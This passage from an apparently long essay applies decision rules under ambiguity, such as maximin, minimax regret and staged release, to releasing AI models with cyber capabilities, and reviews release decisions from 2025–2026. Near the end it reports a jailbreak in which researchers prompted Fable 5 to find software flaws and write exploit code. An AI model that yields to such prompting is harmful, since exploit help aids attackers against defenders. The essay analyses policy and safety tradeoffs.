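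But the enlarged set includes probabilities that the person knows to be false. The coin is fair, but they have to act as if it might land heads only one time in ten. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge a similar problem with Ellsberg's urn. If the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls and a person will hear whether the ball is yellow, the enlarged set puts the chance of red anywhere from 0.2 to 0.56, although the person knows it is one third. The person then prefers Bet III to Bet IV, which reverses the choice the theory was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider think the restriction is more natural in economics and finance, where people often form estimates one period at a time.

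The enlarged set also depends on what the person will learn and when. A developer would need one set before a laboratory trial and another before an attack on a simulated network, and would have to construct a new one if an evaluator proposed a different test. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth model needs a similar restriction, so switching to it does not remove the difficulty.

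### Accepting that one's mind will change

Siniscalchi defends people who refuse free information. In his view, a theory of choice can fully have only two of these three features:

- It allows every attitude to ambiguity.
- It judges each choice only by what can still happen.
- It never leads people to abandon a plan they thought best.

Epstein and Schneider restrict which attitudes to ambiguity are allowed, while Hanany and Klibanoff let choices depend on what can no longer happen. Siniscalchi accepts that people will sometimes abandon their plans, and argues that they should foresee this and choose the best plan they will actually follow.

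Somebody who refuses information is then weighing its value against the value of committing to a plan, rather than showing an aversion to information itself. If they could bind themselves, free information would never hurt, because they could commit to ignoring it. Siniscalchi compares them to smokers who throw away their cigarettes because they know they will be tempted. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because people can control how they think about uncertainty but can't control a craving. Siniscalchi answers that critics should let people reconsider their preferences before judging those preferences, and that if people still hold them afterwards, the critics are only expressing their own taste for consistency.

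That reply seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it's a weak defence for a developer that turns down a test. If the developer guesses wrong, strangers suffer. A company can also bind itself in ways a lone gambler can't, such as by letting an outside body decide what to do after a worrying result. A developer that fears overreacting should decide its response in advance and then run the test.

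### Leaving some choices open

Bradley and Steele drop the assumption that a rule must rank every pair of options. Their rule excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. For the committee member in the coin example who puts *h* at 0.9, finding out could be worth 4.2, 2, 0 or −2.2, depending on what the committee does afterwards, and not finding out is worth 2. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule allows both.

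They prove that their rule always permits people to seek free evidence. It may also permit them to pay to avoid that evidence, but Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities can do better.

The drawback is that the rule often leaves the decision open. In the original release example, it excludes withholding because staged release is better for every *p* up to 0.30, but it doesn't settle the choice between public and staged release. Stewart's rule also narrows the options to those two, then selects the one whose lowest expected value is higher. This produces a decision but brings back the reason to avoid evidence.

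A developer could separate the two questions by running every free test and using the range only to decide whether to release the model. In the test example, this could leave the developer 0.6 worse off, which seems a small loss for removing an excuse not to test.

The evidence does have to be free. Bradley and Steele point out that learning who committed the murder can spoil a detective novel. An uplift test that produces working instructions for making a virus is not free either, since somebody might steal them. Evaluators can therefore have good reasons, unrelated to ambiguity, to turn down a test.

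### Who chooses the range

All these replies take the range of probabilities as given. In the release example, raising the upper end of the range for *p* from 0.30 to 0.45 makes withholding the better choice under the rule. A company that wants to sell its model has a reason to argue for 0.30, and a campaigner who wants to stop the release for 0.45, but neither can use the rule to show that the other is wrong.

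Epstein and Schneider describe a more systematic way to build a set, by including every probability within a fixed distance of a reference estimate. Relative entropy is a standard measure of that distance. With a reference estimate of 0.175, a distance of about 0.05 puts the upper end of the set at 0.30, and a distance of about 0.14 puts it at 0.40, where withholding ties with staged release. But the developer then has to justify the distance, which is no easier than justifying the upper end directly.

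Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' probability estimates, at least takes the choice away from the developer, but the result still depends on how the organisers combine the answers. If ten experts answered like the ten advisers in the earlier example, dropping the one high answer would leave only 0.10, and the developer would switch from withholding the model to releasing it to everyone. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes a way to pool opinions that adds hypothetical experts until the set is rectangular, which can only make the range wider.

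The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin would instead score each estimate for reliability and keep only those that are reliable enough. Someone has to assign the scores, but the experts' track records can help. Al-Najjar and Weinstein report that no test can establish whether a single expert knows the true probabilities, although one can establish whether one expert knows more than another. Organisers could therefore ask the experts to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as how many of a set of newly disclosed flaws attackers will exploit within three months, and give less weight to those who do badly. Skill at such forecasts may not carry over to rare catastrophes.

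A confidence level fixes the width of the range by a statistical rule. Suppose that 4 of 20 comparable releases had done more harm than good. By the Wilson method, a common way of calculating such intervals, the 90 per cent interval for *p* runs from 0.09 to 0.38, and the 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.42. The lowest expected value of staged release is 1.1 over the 90 per cent interval and −0.8 over the 95 per cent interval, so the choice between two conventional levels determines whether the developer withholds the model. The developer should therefore fix the level before looking at the data. It would also have to widen the range to allow for model uncertainty, which no confidence level covers.

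Publishing the bounds makes the developer's judgement easier to challenge. Before testing, a developer could state both ends of the range, the evidence for each, and which results would change them, as it could for any other uncertain quantity. This would make it harder to adjust the range later to suit the decision it wanted. The developer could also publish the values of *p* at which its decision would change (2/9 and 0.4 in the example). A critic who thought that *p* might be 0.35 rather than 0.30 would then know that the difference could not change the decision to stage the release, while one who thought it might be 0.45 would know to look for evidence that *p* could exceed 0.4.

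## What withholding a model costs defenders

The range for *p* covers only the danger of releasing the model. In the example, withholding carries no risk because its payoff is zero in both states, but this is accurate only while attackers have no comparable model. If attackers find a substitute and defenders don't, withholding has its own worst case, and a developer who gives extra weight to worst cases has to count it too.

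### A state in which only attackers have a substitute

Call this third possibility state C. Attackers have a substitute, perhaps one they stole or built in secret, and most defenders have nothing similar. The new payoffs are as invented as the old ones:

| Option | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | −100 | +40 | −20 |
| Staged release | −30 | +20 | −40 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | −120 |

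Zero now means the outcome of withholding the model while attackers have no substitute. Every option loses something in state C because attacks increase whatever the developer does. Public release limits the loss to 20 because all defenders get the same tool, whereas staged release makes some of them wait for it.

The lowest payoffs are −40 for staged release, −100 for public release and −120 for withholding. A developer using maximin therefore chooses staged release. Withholding has gone from first place to last, although states A and B are unchanged.

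This makes maximin look better than it did, but the result depends on how large the loss in state C is. If withholding lost 39 there instead of 120, the developer would go back to withholding the model. Anderson and Zachary (2022) argue in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that planners who use worst-case rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Here, leaving state C off the list would largely determine whether the developer withholds the model.

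Maxmin expected utility requires a range for the new state as well. Let *c*, the probability of state C, lie between 0 and 0.2, keep *p* between 0.05 and 0.30, and give state B the rest. The expected values are:

- public release: 40 − 140p − 60c
- staged release: 20 − 50p − 60c
- withholding: −120c

All three options score lowest when *p* and *c* are at the top of their ranges, where staged release scores −7, public release −14 and withholding −24. Staged release still ranks first under this rule, but withholding drops from second to last.

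State C doesn't help the developer choose between staged and public release, because *c* lowers the expected value of both by the same amount. Public release still has the higher expected value only when *p* is below 2/9. State C matters when the developer is seriously considering withholding the model. In the earlier example, one adviser who put *p* at 0.45 was enough to make the developer withhold it. If *c* could be more than about 4 per cent, the developer would stage the release even after taking that adviser's estimate into account.

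The likelihood of state C depends on how long the developer waits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best model with public weights, GLM-5.3, scores as well as closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier, in line with AISI's July estimate. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with one Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three simulated networks, and Moonshot published its model's weights in November, five months after Anthropic's release. A developer who withholds a model for a year should therefore expect attackers to have something similar for about half that time.

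But defenders can download those weights too. State C is most plausible when attackers have a private source, or when defenders can't run the public model. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, an earlier model. A small hospital can't afford that many, though a state agency can. The hospital could pay to use the model on Moonshot's servers, but it would have to let a foreign company see the weaknesses in its systems.

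A substitute may also do only part of what an attacker needs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Attackers who can find flaws with a substitute may be unable to exploit them, in which case withholding a better model still protects people.

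### Minimax regret

A developer can count what defenders lose even without adding a third state, by using minimax regret, the rule that favoured treating the lake in Hansson's example. If an option's regret in a state is its shortfall from the best payoff available there, the rule selects the option that achieves

min over x in X of { max over s in S of [ best payoff in s − v(x, s) ] }.

For states A and B, the regrets are:

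| Option | State A | State B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staged release | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Withholding | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The developer stages the release. The 40 in the bottom row is the protection defenders lose when the developer withholds a model that would have done more good than harm. Under maximin, with only these two states, that figure did not affect the decision. Adding state C raises the largest regret of withholding to 100 and leaves the largest regrets of the other two options unchanged, so staged release is more clearly the best choice.

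Regret also doesn't depend on whether the developer counts damage that would happen whatever it decides. Earlier, counting the damage of 150 that attackers would do anyway in state B reversed the decision under both maximin and maxmin expected utility. This damage adds the same amount to every option in that state, so every regret stays the same. In a British example from Anderson and Zachary, a planner deciding how many power stations to build doesn't know whether homes will be heated with hydrogen. Under a plain worst-case rule, the cost of hydrogen pipes could determine the number, although the planner's decision doesn't affect that cost. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

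Minimax regret also does slightly better on average than the plain worst-case rule in a simple test. Anderson and Zachary took two equally likely scenarios and three options, and drew all six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule, a difference of 4 per cent. These random problems may not resemble a release decision.

Minimax regret in its basic form does not use probabilities, so Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies to it. The developer would still stage the release even if testing cut *p* to one in 10,000. Manski's *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019) describes a version for people who know only the range in which the probabilities lie. They work out each option's average regret for every probability in the range, then choose the option whose highest average is lowest. With *p* between 0.05 and 0.30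 and only states A and B, the highest averages are 23 for staged release, 30 for public release and 38 for withholding. If *p* fell to one in 10,000, public release would have an average regret of 0.01 and would rank first.

### An option nobody would choose

Minimax regret has a flaw that maximin lacks. Suppose somebody proposes that the company shut down its whole AI service, older models included. In state A this is worth 25, because attackers lose the older models too. In state B it costs 200, because millions of people lose tools they rely on. The regrets are now:

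| Option | State A | State B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Staged release | 55 | 20 | 55 |
| Withholding | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Service shutdown | 0 | 240 | 240 |

The developer now withholds the model. Nobody would choose the shutdown, and adding it doesn't change the other options' outcomes. But it raises the best payoff in state A by 25, which adds 25 to every other option's regret in that state. Staged release already had its maximum regret in state A, so that maximum rises, while withholding has its maximum in the other state and stays at 40.

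This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change what people choose unless they choose the new option. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maxmin expected utility never has this problem, because adding or removing an option doesn't change how the others rank.

People can exploit this flaw to manipulate the decision. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, someone can always design an extra option that makes it the minimax regret choice. A campaigner against release could propose the shutdown, while a sales team could propose publishing the weights without safeguards and paying for everyone's computing, at −300 in state A and +150 in state B. When the sales team's proposal is added to the original three options, the largest regret is 110 for public release, 130 for staged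 release and 150 for withholding, so the company releases the model to everyone.

Comparing options two at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three options in which the rule ranks the second above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third. A committee that voted on them in pairs could choose any of the three, depending on the order of the votes.

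In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of dependence a very serious defect. Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must avoid it. He judges a rule by whether it leaves people worse off, and when minimax regret has a single solution, it never selects an option that does worse than some alternative in at least one state and better in none. This is a fair defence of the rule for a lone planner with a fixed list of options, but it's less convincing for a company where people with something to gain help write the list.

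A range of probabilities makes the manipulation harder. With *p* between 0.05 and 0.30 and the shutdown on the list, the highest average regrets are 30.5 for staged release, 37.5 for public release and 39.25 for withholding, so the developer still stages the release. Including state C also helps, because withholding already has a regret of 100 there. Under the basic rule, the shutdown would then have to be worth more than 70 in state A to change the decision. A developer could also apply the first step of Stewart's rule, which discards any option that never has the highest expected value within the range. That removes the shutdown before anyone calculates a regret.

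### Whom withholding delays

State C assumes that attackers find a substitute before defenders do. Commey examines when this happens and how much it matters, using the constant rates at which sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders find substitutes, λ_S and λ_D. The model discounts the future at a rate ρ, so that a year of access now counts for more than a year of access later. If the developer restricts access, a group with rate λ can expect a discounted total of

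λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

years with a comparable capability. This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

At the assumed rates of 0.95 and 0.70, with ρ at 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. This gives adversaries a modest advantage of about two months. Compared with immediate release, adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years under restriction and defenders lose 0.95. Opportunistic attackers lose nearly all of the 2.86 because they have almost no other source in this model.

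If the rates were reversed, withholding would look much better. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Adversaries can also gain more than defenders from release because they make better use of the model, even if they would have found a substitute sooner. Commey therefore doesn't judge release by the comparison of rates alone.

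The model then adds the other gains and losses to compare four policies overall, none of which withholds the AI model completely. The closest is controlled access, in which the developer keeps the AI model on its own servers and decides who may use it. The others are a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, and publication with almost no restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, but the model assumes that safeguards still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, while making defensive work 13 per cent less effective.

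| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The welfare figures have no natural unit, so only their order and the rough size of the gaps between them matter. The best head start for defenders at baseline is 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit built into the calculation.

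The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of assumptions about thirteen inputs, each varied within set bounds. Controlled access is best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by adversaries has a smaller effect, lowering the share from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. The disagreement about withholding may therefore depend more on how much damage amateurs would do than on how fast state agencies catch up.

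Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of cases when the bounds are narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they are wide. These shares are not probabilities. An analyst could make controlled access look about four times as attractive by admitting to more uncertainty, without any new evidence. The model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for settling on a policy.

Commey also considers an adversary who already has an adequate substitute, which is the situation in state C. Publishing the weights with safeguards then beats controlled access if

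(yearly harm that defenders prevent) + (other yearly benefits) − (yearly harm from added amateur misuse) > ρ × (one-off loss from being unable to recall the weights).

With the baseline figures, defenders would need to prevent harm of about 0.084 a year to justify release, which is less than a seventh of the expected yearly harm from amateurs using a version with no safeguards. So if attackers do have a substitute, a fairly small benefit to defenders is enough. But the formula counts only adversaries who would be equally capable under both policies, which excludes those relying on a rival model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly.

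### What a head start requires

Staged release has come first under most of the rules, but it helps only if the selected defenders finish their work in time. They have to deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer opens the model to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

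[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat attackers in a race with no time limit, and the second adjusts for the date of public release. Suppose that, on average, defenders need two years (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ_S = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds with probability 0.110. An unlimited head start would raise this only to 1/9, or 0.111, because attackers nearly always finish within the first year.

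The result is much better at the baseline rates, where defenders need about five months and attackers a little over a year. A one-year head start then succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If attackers instead need six months on average, which is closer to the measured lag of open-weight models, the chance falls to 55 per cent. Extending the head start indefinitely adds less than one percentage point, whereas doubling the speed at which defenders deploy raises the chance to 71 per cent. A developer with money for a staged release should therefore spend it on helping people check and install patches. Commey suggests tying the end of the head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than a date.

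Landolt and colleagues ask how long the head start should be. In their game, a laboratory chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from the attacker. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more software flaws. Once the defender ships a patch, users install it over about nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days. The attacker can build an exploit for a flaw it has found itself, or wait for the patch and use it to work out the flaw. The laboratory values the defender's welfare but loses a little for each week of delay.

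Every step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the model. For Claude Mythos Preview the estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. A step with a weekly chance of 0.31 takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, so we can add up the waits:

| Who has the new model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
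| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

A side without Mythos Preview uses Claude Opus 4.6. Giving the defender early access turns a three-week deficit into a lead of a week and a half. By this measure, withholding the model from both sides also leaves the defender better off than public release does, because the model speeds up the attacker's short sequence of steps more than the defender's long one. This result counts against the assumption that wide access must favour defenders.

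Because the estimates are uncertain, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of them for each of four successive model upgrades. Giving the defender early access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the upgrade. It did best for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the typical head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix. With two flaws and the estimates at their central values, the best head start was 24 weeks.

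Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The draws vary only the chances of success, not the structure of the game. The five experts who supplied the estimates were all simulated by GPT-5.1 with different instructions, so they are likely to share the same mistakes. The game also has a single defender, who receives the full model and can see how far the attacker has got. It therefore leaves out much of the harm that a staged release does to defenders who have to wait for the model, such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers.

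The game's most important omission is state C. When the laboratory withholds the model, the attacker stays one generation behind until the end and never finds a substitute. This makes both withholding and long head starts look better than they are. The recommended 24-week head start ends around the time a comparable open-weight model would appear, so a longer one would protect defenders much less than the game predicts.

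### The case for wide access

Some security specialists think any list of selected defenders will be too short. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on a long career in the industry to argue that defenders were losing before AI arrived. When his employers hired people to test their networks by breaking in, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. If skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, a better tool adds little to what they can do. But defenders have a large backlog of work, and AI agents could do a lot of it.

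Saxe expects the useful defensive tools to come from people who build on the models: security engineers at thousands of companies, students, academics and hobbyists. An early-access programme for large firms would leave most of them out. He also compares AI with older tools that help both attackers and defenders, such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks. People raised similar fears about those tools, and in his view releasing them openly turned out to be right each time.

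In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) adds that attackers are unlikely to rely on a company's hosted model, where specialist teams can watch them and cut them off, because they can use open weights instead and remove the safety training. He therefore favours wide access to the strongest hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish more weights. Wide access to hosted models is much easier to defend than publishing more weights, since a company can withdraw a hosted model.

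The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar case. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and later to about 200, favouring large and well-known ones. The institute objects that this shuts out smaller defenders without stopping attackers. It cites a test by the security company Aisle in which all eight open models tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. One of those models cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that companies bill for.

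In that test, Aisle gave the open models the relevant piece of code, while Mythos had to find it in a large system. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is far easier than knowing where to look, so the open models may not have been adequate substitutes for Mythos.

The R Street Institute also imagines a bank and an attacker with the same AI system. The bank has the advantage because it can scan its own private code, and because a flaw it fixes stays fixed. This argument works well for software the bank writes itself, but less well for software it buys or downloads, because someone else has to write the patch and an attacker can study public code as easily as the bank can. The contrast between the British government pilot and Project Glasswing fits this distinction.

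### Amateurs and slow patches

Critics of wide access reply that the argument about substitutes applies mainly to skilled attackers. An amateur can't steal a model's weights or train a rival model, so public release may give amateurs their first chance to mount a serious attack. This case is state A in the table. Saxe's point that experts can already break in anywhere doesn't answer the objection, because the danger is that many more people could do what experts do now.

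In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) sees little evidence that criminals have begun using AI to create attacks on previously unknown flaws. They make enough money from years-old flaws that many organisations have never patched. But Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack alone. GPT-6.2 Astra has since done that in AISI's tests, though against a network that nobody was defending.

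If criminals rely on old flaws, a model that finds new ones is also less useful to defenders than it seems. Finding more flaws won't make a hospital safer if it hasn't installed last year's patches. The hospital would gain more from a model that helped its staff install updates without breaking anything. Such a model would be of little use to attackers, so a developer could release it widely while being more careful with the one that finds flaws.

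Amateurs may soon have substitutes for a withheld model. Commey reports AISI's estimate that a long attack on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are public. These figures exclude the labour of setting up the attack, and DeepSeek's model may carry it out less well. Still, the assumption that opportunistic attackers have almost no other source of help is more accurate for the first months after a release than for the years that follow.

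The other common reply is that defenders can't fix flaws as fast as models find them. Saxe's main evidence against a surge in attacks was that none had happened by June 2026. Four months later, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that strained emergency response teams. Lambert thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise then, and expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

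This weakens Saxe's evidence without refuting his position. A disclosure is a flaw that somebody reported, and responders are strained partly because people are repairing things, which Lambert describes as the system apparently working. But when disclosures outpace repairs, wide access does harm that the bank example leaves out. Each published flaw or patch shows attackers where to look, and organisations that patch slowly stay exposed until they catch up. The value of a model to defenders therefore depends on how many people are available to install fixes, and a developer can't increase that number by releasing the model.

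### Ending a delay and recalling a release

A developer that delays a release can still publish the weights later, but it can never recall them once they are published. Waiting therefore has a value that none of the tables so far includes, because each table represents a one-time choice.

Suppose the developer will learn which state it is in after a quarter of the gains and losses have occurred, and can then switch to the best option for that state. A developer who starts by withholding gets nothing for the first quarter in state B and then 40 × 0.75 = 30. In state C it loses 120 × 0.25 = 30 before it acts, and 20 × 0.75 = 15 afterwards. The same calculation for the other starting points gives:

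| First step | Expected value at p = 0.175, c = 0.1 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 9.5 | −14 |
| Withhold, then decide | 17.25 | 6 |
| Stage the release, then decide | 21.6 | 10.25 |
| Public access on own servers, then decide | 22.6 | 8.5 |

Publishing the weights comes last on both measures, because the developer can't act on what it learns afterward. Withholding is better, so critics of open weights are right that a short delay can be worth more than an irreversible release. But the developer does better still by starting with a form of access it can withdraw. In this example, most of the value of waiting comes from being able to change course, and a staged or hosted release keeps that ability while giving defenders something to use.

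The table overstates the value of hosted access in one respect, because an attacker whose account is cut off still knows the flaws they have already found. If half of the loss in state A, instead of a quarter, happened before the developer could stop it, public access on the developer's own servers would be worth 18.3 and staged release 20.3. Staged release would then be best on both measures, but withholding first would still be worth less than either option.

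A developer also learns less by waiting than the example assumes, because laboratory tests can't show how real defenders and attackers will behave. Staged release provides some of that evidence, since selected defenders can report how many flaws they fixed and how long the fixes took, and the developer can see how often people try to abuse the access. The developer learns most from withholding a model when laboratory tests can reveal the danger, for example by checking whether the model gives a novice working instructions for making a virus.

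A developer must also be willing to end the delay. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and its customers' dependence on it, even if it makes no one safer, so a laboratory may keep restrictions longer than the public interest requires. A company may also publish weights too soon to win users, leaving others to bear the harm. Commey recommends that the developer state in advance what would reopen the decision, such as a comparable foreign model, a sharp fall in the cost of running one, or defenders failing to deliver the patches they promised.

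Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the length of that lag gives a rough timetable for this. AISI describes the lag as advance notice of when a capability will be available without the protections a closed developer can apply. If the lag is five or six months, a developer that has withheld a flaw-finding model for that long should assume state C has become likely, raise the range for *c* accordingly, and give the remaining defenders access unless it has evidence that the substitutes are inadequate.

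## What release decisions of 2025 and 2026 reveal about the rules in use

Developers and governments seldom name a decision rule when they explain who may use a model. Matching a decision to a rule therefore requires interpretation, and often several rules would have led to the same choice. The comparison can still show which rules a decision-maker was not following. Four decisions between May 2025 and November 2026 have a public record detailed enough for this comparison.

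### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could seriously help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a danger threshold, and for any model that the company had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public with the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3.

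The restrictions on users were narrow. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, blocked help with long chains of work towards such weapons. Anthropic did not design them to stop somebody looking up the formula of a nerve agent. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic expected some false alarms, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company also had practical reasons to start early. It thought its coming models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold, and starting early let it refine the safeguards before it needed them.

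Two months later OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, "High" for biological and chemical danger. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its choice precautionary. One of its researchers, quoted by Fortune (2025), said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. OpenAI later used nearly identical wording for GPT-5, which suggests the precautionary rating was becoming its default for strong models.

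Both companies acted without waiting for proof of harm, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. Under Anthropic's policy, the company also had to show that a model was safe enough to do without the extra protections. This burden of proof resembles that of the strong principle, but the standard was well short of certainty and the remedy was much milder than a ban.

Expected value supports the same choice. Suppose a filter does 1 unit of harm by blocking legitimate requests and would prevent half of a possible harm of 1,000 units. The filter is worth having whenever the chance of the larger harm is above 0.2 per cent, so a developer can justify it without giving the worst case extra weight. Maximin supports releasing the model with the filter only if the sole alternative is releasing it without one. If the developer can also withhold the model, and attackers have no substitute, maximin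 favours withholding, because some people may get past the filter.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 40, while the R Street Institute put it at about 50. That month OpenAI instead added levels of verification to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and let users who passed the strictest checks use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

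In a letter of 13 May, members of Congress asked the White House's cyber director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on one new system. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had strong ones, went to everyone. Anthropic thus staged the release by capability as well as by time, giving the public most of what the new system could do but not its full hacking ability.

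In the release example, both maxmin expected utility and minimax regret lead to staged release. So does expected value if the probability of state A is above 2/9. Anthropic gave no range for that probability, so nobody can tell from the decision which of these rules comes closest to its reasoning. If Anthropic had followed maximin and considered only states A and B, it would have kept the model from everybody, but it could have followed maximin and still staged the release if it feared that attackers would soon have a substitute.

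OpenAI's wider programme is no better evidence of a different rule. OpenAI may have been less averse to ambiguity, but it may also have trusted identity checks more, or GPT-5.4-Cyber may have been less dangerous than Mythos Preview. As Machina and Siniscalchi warn, outsiders cannot separate a person's estimates from their attitude to ambiguity by looking only at the choice.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

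On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the two models came out, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports with an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries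 such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak in which researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no help beyond the tools they already had, and removing Fable 5 because of it protected almost nobody.

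Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and described prompts meant for defensive work. But the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to take them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

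On 26 June the department let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, probably because the department could choose who used it. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

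By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before broad release.

Many defenders objected to the shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives two examples of what defenders stood to lose: Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes, and a test by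 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in which Mythos combined minor bugs in live code and wrote programs to check whether attackers could exploit them. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the United States also harms itself if its allies' critical infrastructure loses the best defensive tools.

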